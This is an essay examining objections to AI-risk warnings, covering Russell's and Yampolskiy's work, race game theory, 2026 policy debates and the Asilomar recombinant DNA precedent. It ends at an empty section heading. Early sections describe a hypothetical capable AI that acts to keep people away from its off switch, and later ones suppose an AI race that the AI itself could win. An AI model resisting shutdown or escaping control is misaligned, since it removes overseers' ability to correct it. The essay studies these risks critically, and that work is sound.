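# Three common objections to warnings about AI risk: that research cannot be controlled, that the benefits outweigh the risks, and that talk of risk cuts funding

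## Where the three objections come from

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes very large harm because people lose control of it or misuse it. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised this worry in the mid-twentieth century. Many people today respond to the warning without disputing it, saying that nobody can control research, that AI's benefits outweigh its risks, or that talk of risk will cut funding for AI. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called such answers "deflection" to distinguish them from denial, the reply that the danger is not real.

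### The warning

The worry about losing control starts from the ordinary way of building AI, which Russell calls the standard model: a person specifies an objective, and the machine looks for actions that achieve it. In an interview on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), Russell took the example of a self-driving car whose passenger asks for the airport. For the passenger the airport is one wish among thousands, and a call from the hospital about an injured child would cancel it. For a car under the standard model it is the only thing that counts. With weak machines this hardly matters, since engineers can notice the mistake, reset the machine and try a better objective. With a machine more capable than its makers, the reset itself becomes a problem. Almost any objective gives the machine a reason to keep running, because it will fail at the objective if someone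 switches it off. No fear of death has to come into it. A good enough planner will simply include steps that keep people away from the switch, and Russell compares what follows to a chess match that humanity would lose. (The remedy in the book is a machine that treats its objective as uncertain, and so has a reason to let people stop it.)

The worry about misuse depends less on theory. In *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of arguments against taking the danger seriously, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, grants that a critic may find the flaw in any particular accident scenario. But finding that flaw does not help against somebody who builds a dangerous system on purpose, and Yampolskiy considers this the strongest argument the sceptics face.

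### The debate from 2014 to 2019

The modern debate dates from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine far beyond human intelligence could be catastrophic. Bostrom did not claim that such a machine was close. Russell arrived at a similar view from within AI research. Since its first edition in 1995, the standard AI textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig had ended with a section on what would happen if the field succeeded, which reached no firm conclusion. Russell recalls that by 2013 he thought this was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He began illustrating the general response with an imaginary email exchange in which an alien civilization announces that it will land in thirty to fifty years and humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply.

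Many well-known people publicly disagreed with the warnings. Muehlhauser (2015), in *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks*, kept a running list of critics and replies to them, labeling each exchange by topic. The critics include the AI researchers Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the philosopher John Searle and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The labels cover topics such as timelines, consciousness, malevolence and the intelligence explosion (the idea that AI systems might rapidly improve themselves). Two entries are labeled "various", but none of the other labels suggests an argument about governing research, about benefits or about funding. So the written debate of those years was mostly about whether the danger existed, and the three objections came up more in asides and in conversation.

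Some of the asides did get into print. Russell's article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, adapted from the book, quotes Etzioni's complaint that gloomy predictions leave out the medical errors and car accidents AI could prevent. It also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, who told Elon Musk that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis. Etzioni had earlier disputed Bostrom's survey of expert opinion with a survey of his own. In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and a co-author protested that this distracted readers from Bostrom's central argument, which did not depend on when experts expected superhuman AI to arrive.

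### Denial and deflection

In "The Not-So-Great AI Debate", chapter 6 of *Human Compatible*, Russell describes telling a technical audience about the problem and watching the "buts" form. Yampolskiy reproduces the passage at length. Some of the "buts" are denials, which give a reason why the problem can't be real. Others are instant solutions, of the form "can't we just do this?" The rest are deflections, in which people accept that the problems are real but argue against trying to solve them, "either because they're unsolvable or because there are more important things", or because it is best not to mention them at all.

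The three objections fit those grounds, though not equally well. If nobody can control research, there is no point in trying. If talk of risk costs the field money, it is better to keep quiet. The benefits objection belongs under "more important things" only when the speaker accepts the danger and thinks the gains are worth it. People often mean instead that the danger is negligible. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a later and longer survey, counts the claim that benefits far outweigh the risks as a mark of denialism. Its disagreement with Russell's scheme is smaller than it looks, because the claim can have either meaning and one has to ask the speaker which is intended.

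In the best-known remark on the subject by Ng, by contrast, the danger is denied, or at least treated as no concern of the present. Ng said that worrying about superintelligent AI is like worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell replies that when to start on a problem depends on how long the solution will take as well as on when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would propose waiting until 2068 to start work. Russell also thinks the comparison is persuasive because it misrepresents the situation. Nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas a great deal of money and talent is going into more capable AI. A closer comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there.

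The two men are arguing about how much reason there is to worry now. If Ng were right about how distant the risk is, there would be less reason to worry. Someone who says that research cannot be controlled does not address that question.

### Yampolskiy's classification

Yampolskiy's survey collects several dozen sceptical arguments and sorts most of them into six categories.

| Category | Examples of the arguments in it |
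| --- | --- |
| Priorities | Superintelligence is too far off; something else is more important |
| Technical | Superintelligence is impossible; people can always turn it off |
| AI safety | Safety work can't begin yet; AI can never be safe |
| Ethics | A superintelligence would be benevolent; let the smarter beings win |
| Bias | Most AI researchers aren't worried; keep quiet about the risk |
| Miscellaneous | The problem is so easy that ordinary research will solve it; regulation will prevent it |

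This scheme classifies only the funding objection, which it lists under bias as "Keep it Quiet", the view that public discussion of risk could endanger research money, invite regulation and bring on another "AI winter", a period when funding for the field and interest in it fall. An unsorted list at the end, of arguments that Yampolskiy might analyse later, includes the claims that nobody can control research or ban AI and that the risks are minuscule beside benefits such as immortality and free labour. For these two objections, the taxonomy is useful mainly as evidence that a specialist had met them often enough to write them down.

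The label "bias" also needs care. Yampolskiy argues that people whose salaries, reputations and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe, and he compares them to tobacco and oil companies. He reports that senior researchers contacted those who wrote an earlier paper, on AI deliberately built to do harm, because they feared its effect on the field's development and funding. This is decent evidence about why some people make the funding objection, but whether warnings actually reduce funding is a separate question about budgets. Yampolskiy notes a similar worry on the other side, that research into whether safe AI is impossible in principle might cost safety work its funding or put off newcomers.

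### When an objection is beside the point

An objection answers a warning only if the danger would be smaller were the objection true. In the notation of probability, if D is the claim that advanced AI could cause very large harm and O is the objection, then O answers the warning only if P(D | O), the probability of D given that O is true, is lower than P(D). An objection that fails this test can be called rhetorical, in the sense that it may still be true and may still persuade an audience without answering the warning.

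Even if no government or company can slow AI research down, the danger is the same as before or somewhat greater, because somebody will build dangerous systems if they are possible. Even if every public lecture on AI risk costs the field a million dollars in grants, machines with badly specified objectives will behave no differently. Less money might mean slower progress and so less danger, but nobody who makes the funding objection wants that conclusion. Even if AI will prevent most car accidents, it can still be dangerous in other ways. Russell adds that people build AI for its benefits, so without them there would be no risk to discuss, and that there will be no benefits to enjoy if people fail to deal with the risks.

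LeCun's argument, by comparison, passes the test. He holds that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell disagrees, for the reason about the off switch given above, but if LeCun is right, much of the danger goes away.

The test has a limit, because a warning usually comes with a proposal, such as a moratorium (a temporary halt to some research), a law, or more money for safety work. An objection can be irrelevant to the danger but highly relevant to the proposal. If nobody can enforce a moratorium, campaigning for one wastes effort that could go into defences. If a year's delay means a year without new medicines, the people who want the delay should answer for that loss. If alarming talk frightens off funders, it might frighten off the funders of safety research too. In these forms the objections are serious, and it is unfair to call them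 "deflection".

People who accept the danger also use these objections. Yampolskiy uses the term "AI safety skeptic" for someone who believes in AI risk but doubts that safe AI is achievable. His survey also records developers' fear that safety work will slow them down while less careful groups reach human-level AI first, which is close to the claim that research cannot be controlled. Russell is as optimistic about the benefits as the critics are. In a debate with Pinker, published as the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits…* (2020), Russell called safer cars and fewer medical errors a tiny footnote to what AI could do, and imagined medical care and railways becoming nearly free for poor countries.

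### The complaint about weak opponents

Russell writes in chapter 6 that there may be reasonable objections to the view that badly designed superintelligent machines would be a serious risk, but "I have yet to see such an objection". Dihal (2020), one of several reviewers who noticed the context of this sentence, observes in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?* that the chapter opens with an easy target, the argument that calculators and horses have not taken over the world. She wanted Russell to address the harder question of whether superintelligence deserves so much attention when existing AI already harms privacy, safety and the climate. By Russell's definition, that question is a deflection because it concerns what is more important. But the question is reasonable, and a definition that weighs other concerns against "the end of civilization" tends to prejudge the answer.

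The economist Robin Hanson makes a much stronger version of Ng's "too early to worry" argument in *Russell's Human Compatible*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that engineers have nearly always waited for fairly concrete designs before working out how to prevent particular failures, and that a general warning about superintelligence might be like a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500, too early for anyone to do much with. He also complains that Russell never cites Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI might take the form of many small services, none with a wide scope of action, and that Russell dismisses the electronic copying of human brains in a few lines. Hanson's argument about timing assumed that superintelligence was a long way off, and Russell himself suggested something like eighty years. That premise looks much weaker in 2026, but the point about Drexler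 does not depend on dates. Later writers have also found better objections than the ones about calculators. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) looks for flaws in each premise of the argument for existential risk, starting with the claim that superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed.

Russell says he read the bad arguments in articles or heard them at conferences, from well-known AI researchers, and it is reasonable to answer what influential people say. The chapter also covers harder material from Pinker, Brooks and the technology writer Kevin Kelly. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander asks whether Russell goes too far and decides that he does not, because he is defending such a modest claim: if technology keeps advancing, machines will at some point become smarter than people, and maybe we should worry about that. Hanson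 answers that Russell asks for much more than worry, since he wants the whole field to give up its standard way of building machines.

The debate with Pinker is the best place to see Russell face a strong opponent who could reply. Pinker argued that no competent engineer gives a machine a single goal (cars have brakes and mufflers as well as engines), and that the disaster stories need designers foolish enough to hand over the planet's infrastructure without a test. He also raised a version of the benefits objection, saying that fear had already deprived the world of much nuclear power and many genetically modified crops, and could hold back AI in the same way. Russell accused him of putting up "one straw man after another". The machine that turns everything into paperclips, for instance, was only a thought experiment about how hard it is to foresee what a harmless-looking goal will lead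 to. Each man thought the other was attacking a position nobody held. Pinker's two arguments also depend on each other, because the benefits lost to fear are a good reason not to worry if the danger is tiny, but a much weaker one if it isn't.

Hanson's and Grace's points are about whether the danger is real, so they do not show that Russell was unfair to the three deflections. To show that, a critic would have to argue that he answered only the crude versions, and this complaint has some merit for the claim that research cannot be controlled. As Alexander describes it, Russell replies by listing obvious cases in which people have controlled research, such as the ethical agreements on gene editing. One such case refutes the claim that nobody can ever control research, but it leaves open whether AI is enough like gene editing for the same methods to work.

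## The claim that AI research cannot be controlled

A careful version of the objection allows that people have governed some kinds of research, such as gene editing, but holds that AI is a harder case, for four reasons:

1. Knowledge spreads. Once some people can build a technology, others will copy it or work it out for themselves.
2. The rewards are huge, so somebody will always want to do the work.
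3. Many companies and countries are able to do it, so one that abstains changes little.
4. Whoever holds back loses to whoever does not.

If all four are true, AI research will go ahead whatever anyone decides.

### Simultaneous invention

The fullest recent defence of this view comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that people discover technologies rather than choose them, and they rely heavily on cases of simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886, on different continents. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876. Kelly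 (2010) had already generalised from such cases: if technology converges as biological evolution does, a replay of history would produce the same inventions in much the same order.

These are good evidence that any one inventor is replaceable. If Hall had taken up farming, the world would still have had cheap aluminium. But nobody in 1886 was trying to prevent cheap aluminium, so we can learn little from the case about what happens when most of the people who could do a piece of work agree not to do it. Large rewards also do not always bring quick results. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, points out that Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial infections killed around 300,000 Americans a year in that period.

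Barnett and colleagues address counterexamples such as nuclear power, which they say countries could restrict because coal and gas do the same job for a similar price. They compare AI instead to nuclear weapons, which have no substitute and which many countries built, because AI could raise productivity in almost every kind of work and a country without it would soon fall far behind. Near the start of the essay, they claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". Later they write that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible, and that only giving it up entirely is impossible. The later claim is much easier to defend, but if it is right, most of what people who want to slow AI down are asking for may be possible.

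### Bostrom's conjecture

Bostrom gave the idea of inevitability a more exact form, which he called the technological completion conjecture. In *Superintelligence* he conjectures that people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, so long as scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease". (The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture* lists a version from 2009.)

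People tend to leave out the condition when they repeat Bostrom's conjecture. He predicts only what will follow if research efforts continue. The condition concerns research in general, so the conjecture would still apply if AI research alone halted for ten years. If the rest of science carried on, somebody would presumably come back to AI. But the conjecture doesn't specify when capabilities will arrive, which will come first, or who will get them. A person could accept it and also expect superintelligence in the year 3000, after centuries of work on making it safe.

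Bostrom does not conclude that policy is futile. He imagines an official who wants to cut a field's funding because of where the research may lead, and scientists who object that someone will do it anyway. Grace reads him as rejecting the scientists' argument. He says people rarely make this argument when an official proposes to increase a field's funding, even though the increase would also be a waste if money made no difference to what gets invented.

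### The race in September 2026

President Donald Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, both argued in September 2026 that whoever holds back on AI will lose. On September 12, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed. The next day, a reporter in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were bringing up "things that won't happen". Johnson made the same argument about the race with China without denying the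 risks. He wanted some safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away", and he thought that losing the lead to China would threaten national security.

On Monday, China's foreign ministry responded to Amodei rather than to Trump. Amodei had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger and had asked the United States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the governance of AI and serve nobody's interest. *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, adds that Guo called on all parties to promote "the open and inclusive development of AI" together. The harsher phrase "Cold War playbook"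 comes from an editorial in the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, not from the ministry. In these remarks, Guo neither offered to slow down nor said that slowing down was impossible.

Trump argued that America should not hold back, because China would then win. He did not say that research is beyond control either. One of his advisers, the investor David Sacks, told the company heads that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", which makes sense only if they can stop.

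### Two games

Whether holding back means losing depends on how racing affects the player who races. Suppose two players, A and B, each choose to slow down or race without knowing the other's choice. The table lists A's payoff first and then B's, and higher numbers are better.

| Choices | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both slow | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| A slows, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 3 |
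| A races, B slows | 4, 0 | 3, 0 |
| Both race | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is A's best choice whatever B does. If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. If A thinks B will slow with probability p, slowing gives A an average of 3p, and racing gives 4p + (1 − p), which is 3p + 1. Racing is better by 1 for every value of p, so learning about B's intentions would not change A's choice. B reasons in the same way, so both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing. The blog Continuations describes the AI companies as stuck in this position, where none can slow down alone without losing ground but all would gain if they slowed together.

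The assurance game swaps the top two payoffs. Racing alone is now worse than slowing together, because racing also endangers the racer. *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) gives a reason one might expect this of AI. In an ordinary arms race one side can pull ahead and win, but in an AI race the winner may be the AI itself. Slowing is now worth 4p to A, and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, so slowing is at least as good as racing when p is at least one half.

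People switch between the two games without noticing. In TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, John Strand, who owns a computer security company, compares the situation to the atomic arms race and says that slowing down works only if each side believes "the other guy is going to slow down too". He means this as a reason for pessimism, but his condition fits the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who was certain that the other would slow down would still do better to race.

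### How much danger changes the game

The race version of the objection assumes a prisoner's dilemma, and therefore that racing is not very dangerous for the racer. Grace assigns payoffs to a version of the game to show how dangerous racing would have to be for this assumption to fail. A player loses one unit by building advanced AI, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. If one or both players build, there is some chance of a catastrophe in which each loses ten units.

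She sets that chance at 50 percent. Building alone is then worth −1 on average, because the equal chances of gaining 10 and losing 10 cancel out, leaving only the cost of building. That is worse than the 0 each player gets if nobody builds. If the other player builds, however, building is worth −6 and not building is worth −10. So each player should do whatever the other does, as in the assurance game.

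Her set-up also works for other probabilities. If d is the chance of catastrophe, building alone is worth 9 − 20d, which is positive when d is below 45 percent, and the game is then a prisoner's dilemma. Building against a rival who also builds is worth −1 − 10d, which is better than the −10 from not building as long as d is below 90 percent. Above 90 percent, nobody has a reason to build.

The 45 percent threshold is high enough that it could seem to support racing if the danger is real but moderate. It depends, however, on numbers that Grace says plainly she made up, in which a catastrophe that destroys everything is no worse than losing the race. If the catastrophe is a loss of 100 units instead of ten, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma at a 9/110, or about 8 percent, chance of catastrophe. The 90 percent boundary doesn't change, because a player who holds back while the other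 builds faces the same risk of catastrophe anyway. Grace also reports that the median machine learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. On that estimate, which game the players are in is a close call and depends on how much worse extinction is than losing the race.

Much of the dispute about control is about how dangerous AI is. The argument that "we can't slow down, because they won't" works only if the risk is small or losing to a rival would be nearly as bad as extinction. Some of Grace's friends argued that losing would be that bad, because a rival might have worse values or might foolishly make half-considered values permanent. Even a small chance of winning safely would then be worth a great deal. Grace doubts this, arguing that most people with that much intelligence at their disposal would probably create something good.

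Control is possible even in a real prisoner's dilemma. If racing carries a penalty of more than 1, slowing becomes the best choice whatever the other player does. Repetition can also help. If each player slows until the other races, and always races after that, slowing is worthwhile when the chance of a further round is at least one in three. But a penalty requires somebody who can detect racing and punish it, and repetition doesn't help if the first round settles the contest.

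### Steering without stopping

One reply is that people who cannot stop research may still be able to steer it. Grace counts three things as slowing down dangerous AI: reducing the pace of the whole field, moving effort from riskier work to safer work, and halting particular kinds of work until there is strong reason to think them safe. None of these requires preventing advanced AI forever. She suspects that people who think about AI risk habitually treat any force, however small, as unlimited, and so dismiss rules that would miss some dangerous projects and delays that would eventually end.

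Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, makes this reply directly to Barnett and colleagues. He rejects total determinism and thinks people can achieve "differential" development by deliberately bringing some technologies forward ahead of others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also proposes steering, since he says that pacing does not mean halting the training of models. Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else, and only the other two depend on what rivals do. Amodei had sounded more fatalistic in January, when Quartz took him to be arguing that the prize was too great for anyone inside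 the race to be trusted to slow it.

This reply defeats the claim that AI research will take the same course whatever anyone decides. It is weaker against the race argument, because steering can take time. If a company spends an extra six months testing a model, its competitors see a six-month delay. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that safety measures affect the race with China so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. If he is right, a good deal of steering is possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, because it hardly changes the payoffs. This defence applies only to measures that cause little delay, so it would not cover a long moratorium.

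Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk whom Grace quotes, thinks that restraint by the leading developers only postpones the deadline, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. He expects that two years after one group is able to destroy the world, five others will be. Grace answers that a year contains eight billion person-years, in which safety research, public opinion and relations between countries can all change. Amodei thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about the risks from such weak models, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce those risks. If Yudkowsky is right about how knowledge spreads, researchers still have to find a working safety method before the delay ends, and neither Grace nor Amodei can promise that they will.

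### Safety work when AI is coming anyway

One can also accept the objection and conclude that work on safety should start sooner, because if advanced AI will arrive whatever anyone does, the open question is whether it will be safe. This seems right as an answer to anyone who treats inevitability as a reason to stop worrying.

Safety work is less obviously worthwhile when a rival is racing, and Grace uses a more elaborate model for this case. Two players divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of each player's safety work also benefits the other. The rival puts everything into speed. An AI without safety work has a 7 percent chance of causing doom and a further 7 percent chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival is also somewhat more likely than the first player to spoil a good outcome. The first player has an even chance of winning if it also puts everything into speed,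 and is sure to lose if it puts everything into safety. In this model, the first player still does best by putting everything into safety, because this takes the rival halfway to a safe system, which is worth more than the lost chance of winning.

The result depends on half of the research carrying over to the rival. If the rival ignored the research, the first player would lose the race and make nobody safer. Grace claims only that the model's answer is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows.

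The reply also does not dispute that research cannot be controlled, only what follows from that. Barnett and colleagues conclude from the same premise that everyone should speed up, but their conclusion also depends on the claim that full automation will be good for people. One reason Amodei gives for building AI at all is that abstaining might simply leave it to authoritarian powers. And as Grace complains, some people who dismiss coordination as hopelessly ambitious are willing to try to design a perfectly good superintelligence, which does not look any easier.

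### Beliefs that confirm themselves

Barnett and colleagues end their essay by inviting software engineers to join them and "help accelerate the inevitable". The invitation is consistent with their view, because they accept that the timing can change. But an engineer who believes the work will happen anyway has one less reason to refuse it, so the work gets done sooner as more engineers come to believe this.

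In the assurance game, each player's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to slow. If A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B will slow, slowing has an expected value of 2.4 and racing 2.2, so A slows. At 40 percent, slowing has an expected value of 1.6 and racing 1.8, so A races. If both players start from 40 percent, both race, each sees its suspicion confirmed, and they get 1 each instead of 4. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes a critic of Amodei who connects this with the "security dilemma", in which one country takes steps to defend itself and another sees them as aggression. Beijing's response to Amodei's September essay fits this pattern. He proposed cooperation with China on pacing together with continued limits on chips, and the Global Times called the proposal containment. ABC News carried remarks by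 Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, who asked what cooperation on safety could look like on those terms.

Talk can also raise the estimate. Grace observed in 2022 that if only the fear of China barging ahead kept the United States from restricting AI, then China was in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. Neither government made that offer at the summit in Washington in late September 2026. They did agree to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. The channel does not limit anyone's research, but it could still matter in an assurance game, where each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

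A hopeful belief about the other player would not matter in a prisoner's dilemma, and even in an assurance game it has to be true, because a player who slows down while the other races gets 0, the worst payoff in the table. Grace does not recommend slowing down in the hope of a good outcome when the other side is known to be racing.

Trust is even harder when there are more players. Suppose that slowing pays off only if every rival slows too, and that each has an independent 90 percent chance of doing so. With six rivals, the chance that all of them slow is about 53 percent, just enough to make slowing worthwhile, but with seven it is about 48 percent, and racing is better. So the objection is much stronger if dozens of groups can do frontier research than if only a handful can.

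It is pessimistic to assume that rivals decide independently, because they often have the same reasons for holding back. Grace notes that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, with no treaty or inspectors, because almost everyone can see that it is a bad idea. Governments with similar interests can also pass similar laws without a central agreement. In 2022 Grace guessed, admitting that she had little evidence, that convincing the ten most relevant heads of AI laboratories would be enough for a decent slowdown. By September 2026 Amodei, Altman and Musk were all calling for a slowdown, but Trump was not convinced.

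## Whether dangerous research has been restrained before

The usual reply to the claim that nobody can control research is that people have already done so. Russell and others take their best examples from genetics. In 1974 molecular biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA spliced together from different organisms) because they feared creating new diseases. The United States, Europe and much of the rest of the world now forbid editing an embryo and letting it grow into a child. Both examples are genuine, but the biologists' halt lasted only about seven months, and a Chinese scientist has already produced edited children.

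### The halt on recombinant DNA

In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a class at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory about an experiment she and Berg were planning. They wanted to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, complained to Berg. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair, Berg was indignant but gave up the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to splice genes, which in Berg's words "made it possible for anybody to do anything". Scientists began ringing Berg to ask for materials, and he found that callers with alarming plans had given the dangers no thought.

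In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Baltimore, Boyer and Cohen, published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment until the hazards were clearer. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. For the much larger class of experiments that put animal DNA into bacteria, they asked only that scientists think carefully first. They also called for an international meeting early in 1975 and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee. They admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile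 experiments would have to wait.

Nobody had to observe the halt, but Robert Cook-Deegan knew of no violation when he wrote *Do Research Moratoria Work?* for the American bioethics commission in 1997. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, also found that everyone observed the halt, including scientists who disagreed with it. She adds that Berg's committee kept the list of experiments short partly so that others would accept it.

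### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The international meeting was held in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. About 150 people came, including 60 from outside the United States and 16 reporters who had agreed not to file stories until the meeting ended. The scientists were soon deadlocked. James Watson, who had signed the letter and regretted it, wanted to lift the halt with or without rules. On the last evening, several lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable if their work hurt anybody, which, as Berg recalled, "put the fear of God into the audience". The next morning, the organizers proposed that most of the work resume under four levels of precaution and that a few experiments still wait. A large majority agreed. Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the proposal.

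The new NIH committee adopted the proposals as interim rules almost at once, and full guidelines followed in the summer of 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how they worked. Each experiment had a physical containment rating, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out), and a biological containment rating, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, scientists had to use a strain of *E. coli* so weak that only one bacterium in 100 million was likely to survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, they also had to check the survival rate by feeding the bacteria to animals.

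The guidelines had more force than the letter, because NIH paid for most of the research and could stop paying. Companies did not have to follow them, but Grace found that they did so more rigorously than most universities, because they had stronger incentives and more money to spend on safety. Some politicians wanted stricter controls. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents heard more than 100 hours of testimony. The council then wrote the NIH rules into local law. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills, including one that threatened offenders with prison, but none passed.

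Cook-Deegan counts two known breaches of the guidelines. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich and Peter Seeburg, junior researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat genes with a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that the NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. They apparently did not know the difference between approval and certification when they began. But Ullrich learned on February 4 that the plasmid was uncertified, and he destroyed the bacteria only on March 19, more than two weeks after confirming that he had cloned the insulin gene. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid, which was less safe than the first. In May the laboratory announced that it had cloned the first mammalian gene and did not mention the earlier attempt. A reporter for *Science* exposed it in September. The university and NIH investigated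 but punished nobody, though a federal judge in a later patent case doubted that they had found all the facts.

The other breach was deliberate. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without permission from his university or NIH. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. The Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982) records that the government withheld $162,283 from one of those grants. For three years Cline also had to attach the report of the investigation to certain grant applications. Even suspicion could interrupt funding. Charles Thomas of Harvard, who openly called the dangers imaginary, had his recombinant DNA grants suspended for five months over missing paperwork before investigators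 cleared him.

By then NIH was already loosening the rules. It had begun to revise them within two years, and its director, Donald Fredrickson, titled the chapter of his memoir on 1979 to 1981 "Winding Down". Experience had shown that the dangers were very small. The guidelines still existed in 2015, but Grace writes that they placed few constraints on anyone by then.

So biologists never had to hold back for long from work they badly wanted to do. Cook-Deegan compares them to racing drivers. He thinks it was one thing to ask them to keep their positions for a few laps under a caution flag, but would have been "quite another to put a permanent governor on the engine". He expects that heavier, less flexible or scientifically doubtful rules would have led to more breaches.

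### How far Asilomar is a precedent

Martin Rees, the British astronomer, suspects that biologists could agree in 1975 because there were so few of them, and that competition and commercial pressure would make such an agreement harder now. There was little to sell at the time. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* notes that there had "as yet been no practical application of the new techniques". Berg said that the prospect of products later made people lose interest in banning the research.

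This is a good objection to treating the 1974 halt as a model, but it is weaker against the guidelines. By 1977 several laboratories were racing to clone the insulin gene, with a patent at stake, and Ullrich still threw away his bacteria and started again. Companies also followed the guidelines, though they were not bound by them. But nobody was asking those companies to give up their products, only to make them more carefully.

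J. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies the history of biology, argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that the real legacy of Asilomar is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which protected their freedom for a while but eventually produced distrust. The organizers deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of human beings off the agenda. Berg and his co-organizer David Baltimore say that the meeting succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions. One of the lawyers, Alexander Capron, told the audience that it was not competent to weigh the risks against the benefits, because "That is a social decision". The biologist and historian Matthew Cobb recalls in Undark's *Matthew Cobb on the Ethics of Genetic Engineering* that some critics were invited but stayed away because they expected to be token dissenters.

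Hurlbut is writing about democracy, but the narrow agenda also limits what we can learn from Asilomar about controlling research. The hazard discussed there was an infection that would reach the scientists and their staff first. Asilomar therefore does not show whether scientists would hold back from work that was safe for them but objectionable for other reasons. That question came up later, over human embryos.

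### Heritable gene editing

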